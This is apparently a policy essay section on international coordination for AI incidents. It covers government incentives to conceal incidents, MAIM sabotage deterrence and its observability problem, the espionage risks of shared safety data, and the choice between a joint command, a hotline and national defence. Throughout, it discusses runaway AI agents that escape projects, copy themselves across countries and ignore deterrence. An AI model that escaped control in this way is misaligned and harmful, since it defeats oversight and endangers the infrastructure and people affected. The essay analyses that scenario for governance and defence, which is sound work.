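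A joint body works much better when all its members want the incident to stop. But a member may want to stop an incident and still have reason to hide it. Suppose an agent escapes from a secret military project and enters another country's networks. The government behind the project needs that country's help, but asking for it would reveal the project. It would probably try to contain the agent alone and warn the other country only after that had failed.

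### Why a state might hide its own company's incident

Governments also have more ordinary reasons to keep quiet. A report could drive a leading company's customers to foreign competitors and help lawyers sue it. Disease outbreaks have caused large losses of business. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS outbreak. After Ebola, even African countries without cases lost tourists. Similarly, foreign hospitals that read about one runaway agent might cancel contracts with every AI company from its developer's country.

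A simple calculation shows when reporting is still worthwhile. Let H be the help a state gains by reporting, E the cost of exposure, d the chance that others will discover an incident it conceals, and P the penalty for concealment. P includes the damage to the state's reputation as well as any fine. A state that reports ends up with H − E. A state that conceals expects to lose dP on average. Reporting therefore pays when H − E is greater than −dP, or

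H + dP > E.

With H = 2, E = 5 and P = 10, the state does better by reporting when 2 + 10d is greater than 5, so the chance of discovery, d, must exceed 30%. If there were no chance of discovery, this state would stay silent because the embarrassment would outweigh the help.

Adding an independent sensor raises the chance of detecting a concealed incident. If one outside sensor has a 20% chance of revealing the incident, a second with the same chance and its own source of evidence raises the total to 36%, because the chance that both miss it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The table compares this improvement with the effects of other changes.

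| Situation | H | E | P | d needed | Actual d | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outside sensor | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30% | 20% | Conceals |
| Two independent sensors | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30% | 36% | Reports |
| One sensor, and partners agree not to punish honest reports | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10% | 20% | Reports |
| One sensor, and partners offer more help | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10% | 20% | Reports |
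| Two sensors, but a weak penalty | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 120% | 36% | Conceals |

In the last row, reporting would not pay even if discovery were certain. Detection works only if being caught hurts more than owning up.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca led to stricter vaccination rules for pilgrims. It rose among countries that had not reported before after an international scheme began to supply vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks. Mathematical work by He (2023), in *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic*, suggests that a state is more willing to report truthfully when it faces the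 same choice repeatedly, because lying now can make others trust it less later. Two AI offices that expect to deal with each other for years should therefore report more truthfully than two that expect to deal with each other in only one crisis.

Outside detection also seems to help in public health. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet access and a free press to faster outbreak reports, although countries with both may also have better hospitals. AI incidents have fewer independent observers than disease outbreaks do. Cloud companies, victims and volunteer investigators could all make detection more likely, especially if they could report to a joint body without going through the responsible company's government.

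States rarely act as the single, careful decision-maker assumed in the calculation. A company may hide the incident from its own government, as local officials hid SARS cases from theirs. The same formula applies to the company, with its own values for H, E, d and P. A heavy penalty may also lead a government that has already kept quiet for a week to stay quiet, so the rules should penalize a late report less than no report.

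### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

A state that is secretly building the most powerful AI in the world won't report its own project, whatever the penalty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence for this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a country that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. This threat should deter every country from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

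Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because states threaten to attack before a rival finishes building an AI system rather than to retaliate after an attack. A state that relies on MAIM must therefore know how close its rival is to finishing.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that spying on rivals' AI projects would work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Finally, spying could provoke a conflict, since an agency that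 monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China buying huge numbers of chips for an ordinary national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a new design that put China far ahead. If each government fears that such a mistake is about to lead the other to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

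Another critic, Wildeford, observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the threat assumes a level of progress that outsiders can monitor and stop in time. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if it saw the other about to gain a decisive advantage.

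Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence. Frightened governments would consider sabotage even without a theory of deterrence. MAIM would at least make the danger more predictable, by having governments explain what would provoke them and agree to inspections. The threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept them. They also think there would be time to act, because most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They offer such research as one red line and argue that others can stay vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

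MAIM did not create the observability problem, but the problem is far more serious for a policy of sabotage than for a policy of sending messages. A government that misreads its rival and wrecks a data centre may start a war, whereas asking a mistaken question would waste only a little time. The defence of MAIM also depends on inspections that rivals have yet to accept. If those inspections worked well enough to guide sabotage safely, they might support an agreement that needed much less sabotage.

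*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could also be dangerously destabilizing. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of physical attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But companies need strong security to prevent theft of their model weights, and a rival may not be able to tell whether that security is meant to stop theft or sabotage.

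MAIM also offers little protection against a runaway agent. Its threats could make a government more careful about what it builds, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that deterrence probably would not work on an uncontrolled AI system, which may not care about punishment.

### When safety data help an attacker

If some governments are preparing to sabotage each other's AI projects, the information held by a joint safety centre could help them do it. For example, members might send the centre regular reports on chip failures, outages and emergency contacts at their largest data centres. Staff could use these reports to spot an AI agent spreading between sites, but a hostile member could also use them to learn which sites matter most and how quickly they recover from damage.

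Arms inspections raise the same problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a treaty banning a certain weapon from military bases. To prove compliance, a state has to reveal where its bases are, which makes them easier to attack.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this trade-off mathematically. One state could secretly arm, and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't risk it, which sets a minimum level of openness. But more openness also shows the inspecting state how to fight more effectively. Beyond some maximum, the inspecting state would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

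Suppose inspections must catch at least 60% of violations to deter cheating (the figures here are invented). If inspections can catch up to 80% before they reveal enough to make an attack tempting, any detection rate from 60% to 80% will work. If an attack becomes tempting at 50%, no rate is safe, even if both states sincerely want a deal. The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

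The trade-off contributed to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what it learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington. Coe and Vaynman also note that the most successful naval limits between the world wars covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

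Data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what happens inside them. Daley thinks records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can put its computing power to work and which sites serve its security agencies. He describes a vicious circle in which one state shares less data because it fears spying, and the other has doubts about what is missing and demands more access. Better AI makes this worse, because a state has to consider what a rival's future systems might infer from the data it shares today.

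He recommends "filterability", which means that the state under inspection should be able to check what the centre collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting its staff to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tests, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a determined government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests the simpler precaution of building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors come across fewer secrets. Belfield thinks an allied AI project could become the main place where rivals check each other's promises, but that would require very strong security against spies.

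An incident body can avoid much of this trouble by asking for logs only after a few technical facts match. It should probably also not ask for routine reports on how data centres recover from failures, since those help saboteurs more than they help anyone trace an agent.

### Joint command, a narrow channel or national defence alone

Supporters of a joint command can argue that nobody has time to negotiate while an AI system is copying itself through several countries. If one government delays, copies on its territory can restart the attack everywhere else. NORAD shows that two countries can agree on rules beforehand and still keep control of the decisions they care about most. A commander who could only order short pauses would do limited harm by mistake. The staff would also need years of practice together, so governments can't wait for an emergency to create the command. Some losses of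 control may be irreversible, and a duty centre that never has to act would cost very little by comparison.

A narrow channel is much easier to defend politically. Rivals have maintained such arrangements when they could agree on almost nothing else, while the more ambitious US-Russian warning centre in Moscow never opened. A channel would help with the most dangerous misunderstanding, in which one government mistakes another's accident for an attack. It requires no foreign commander and very little secret information, and a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. Kelly and colleagues add that AI poses risks neither the United States nor China can manage alone, so cooperation on them is not a concession. Governments could expand the channel later if it worked.

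A major advantage of national defence over a joint monitoring body or command is that it doesn't depend on anyone else's honesty. A hospital with offline records and well-patched software is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway agent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* calls for disciplined monitoring, dedicated teams and resources placed where responders will need them. A country can organize all of these by itself, and no partner can withdraw them during a dispute over tariffs. The money and skilled people that an international body would need might prevent more harm if they went to local hospitals and power companies instead.

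These positions overlap, since every country needs its own defences and a joint command would also need a hotline. Their supporters disagree mainly about the facts in the table.

| Open question | Answer that favours joint command | Answer that favours a narrow channel | Answer that favours national defence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast do serious incidents cross borders? | Within minutes or hours | Over days | They seldom cross borders |
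| Can anyone stop the system at its source? | Yes, but only if an order comes quickly | Yes, once somebody tells the right government | Often not, because strangers run their own copies |
| Will other governments be honest? | Yes, among close allies | Often enough to be useful | Not when it matters |
| What does a useful warning reveal? | Logs that allies can safely share | A few technical facts | Too much |
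| How long does a lead in AI last? | Not long enough to be worth hiding from allies | Not long enough to be worth hiding from rivals | Long enough to be worth hiding from everyone |

The incidents of 2026 answer the first two questions only for today's systems. Those incidents lasted days or weeks, and the developer could stop the agents once it understood what was happening. More capable agents may move faster, and some may run on stolen or public models. A few years of near-miss reports would show how quickly these conditions are changing. Exercises could measure how long a request from a foreign hospital takes to reach an AI company's night staff.

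It is much harder to find out how long a lead in AI lasts. Daley thinks rivals will want to warn each other if both expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large lead would be decisive, the country in front has no reason to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a lasting lead possible once AI systems do AI research by themselves, while other analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect spies to wipe out any advantage. A country that welcomes a channel while slightly ahead could stop answering messages if its companies pull far in front.
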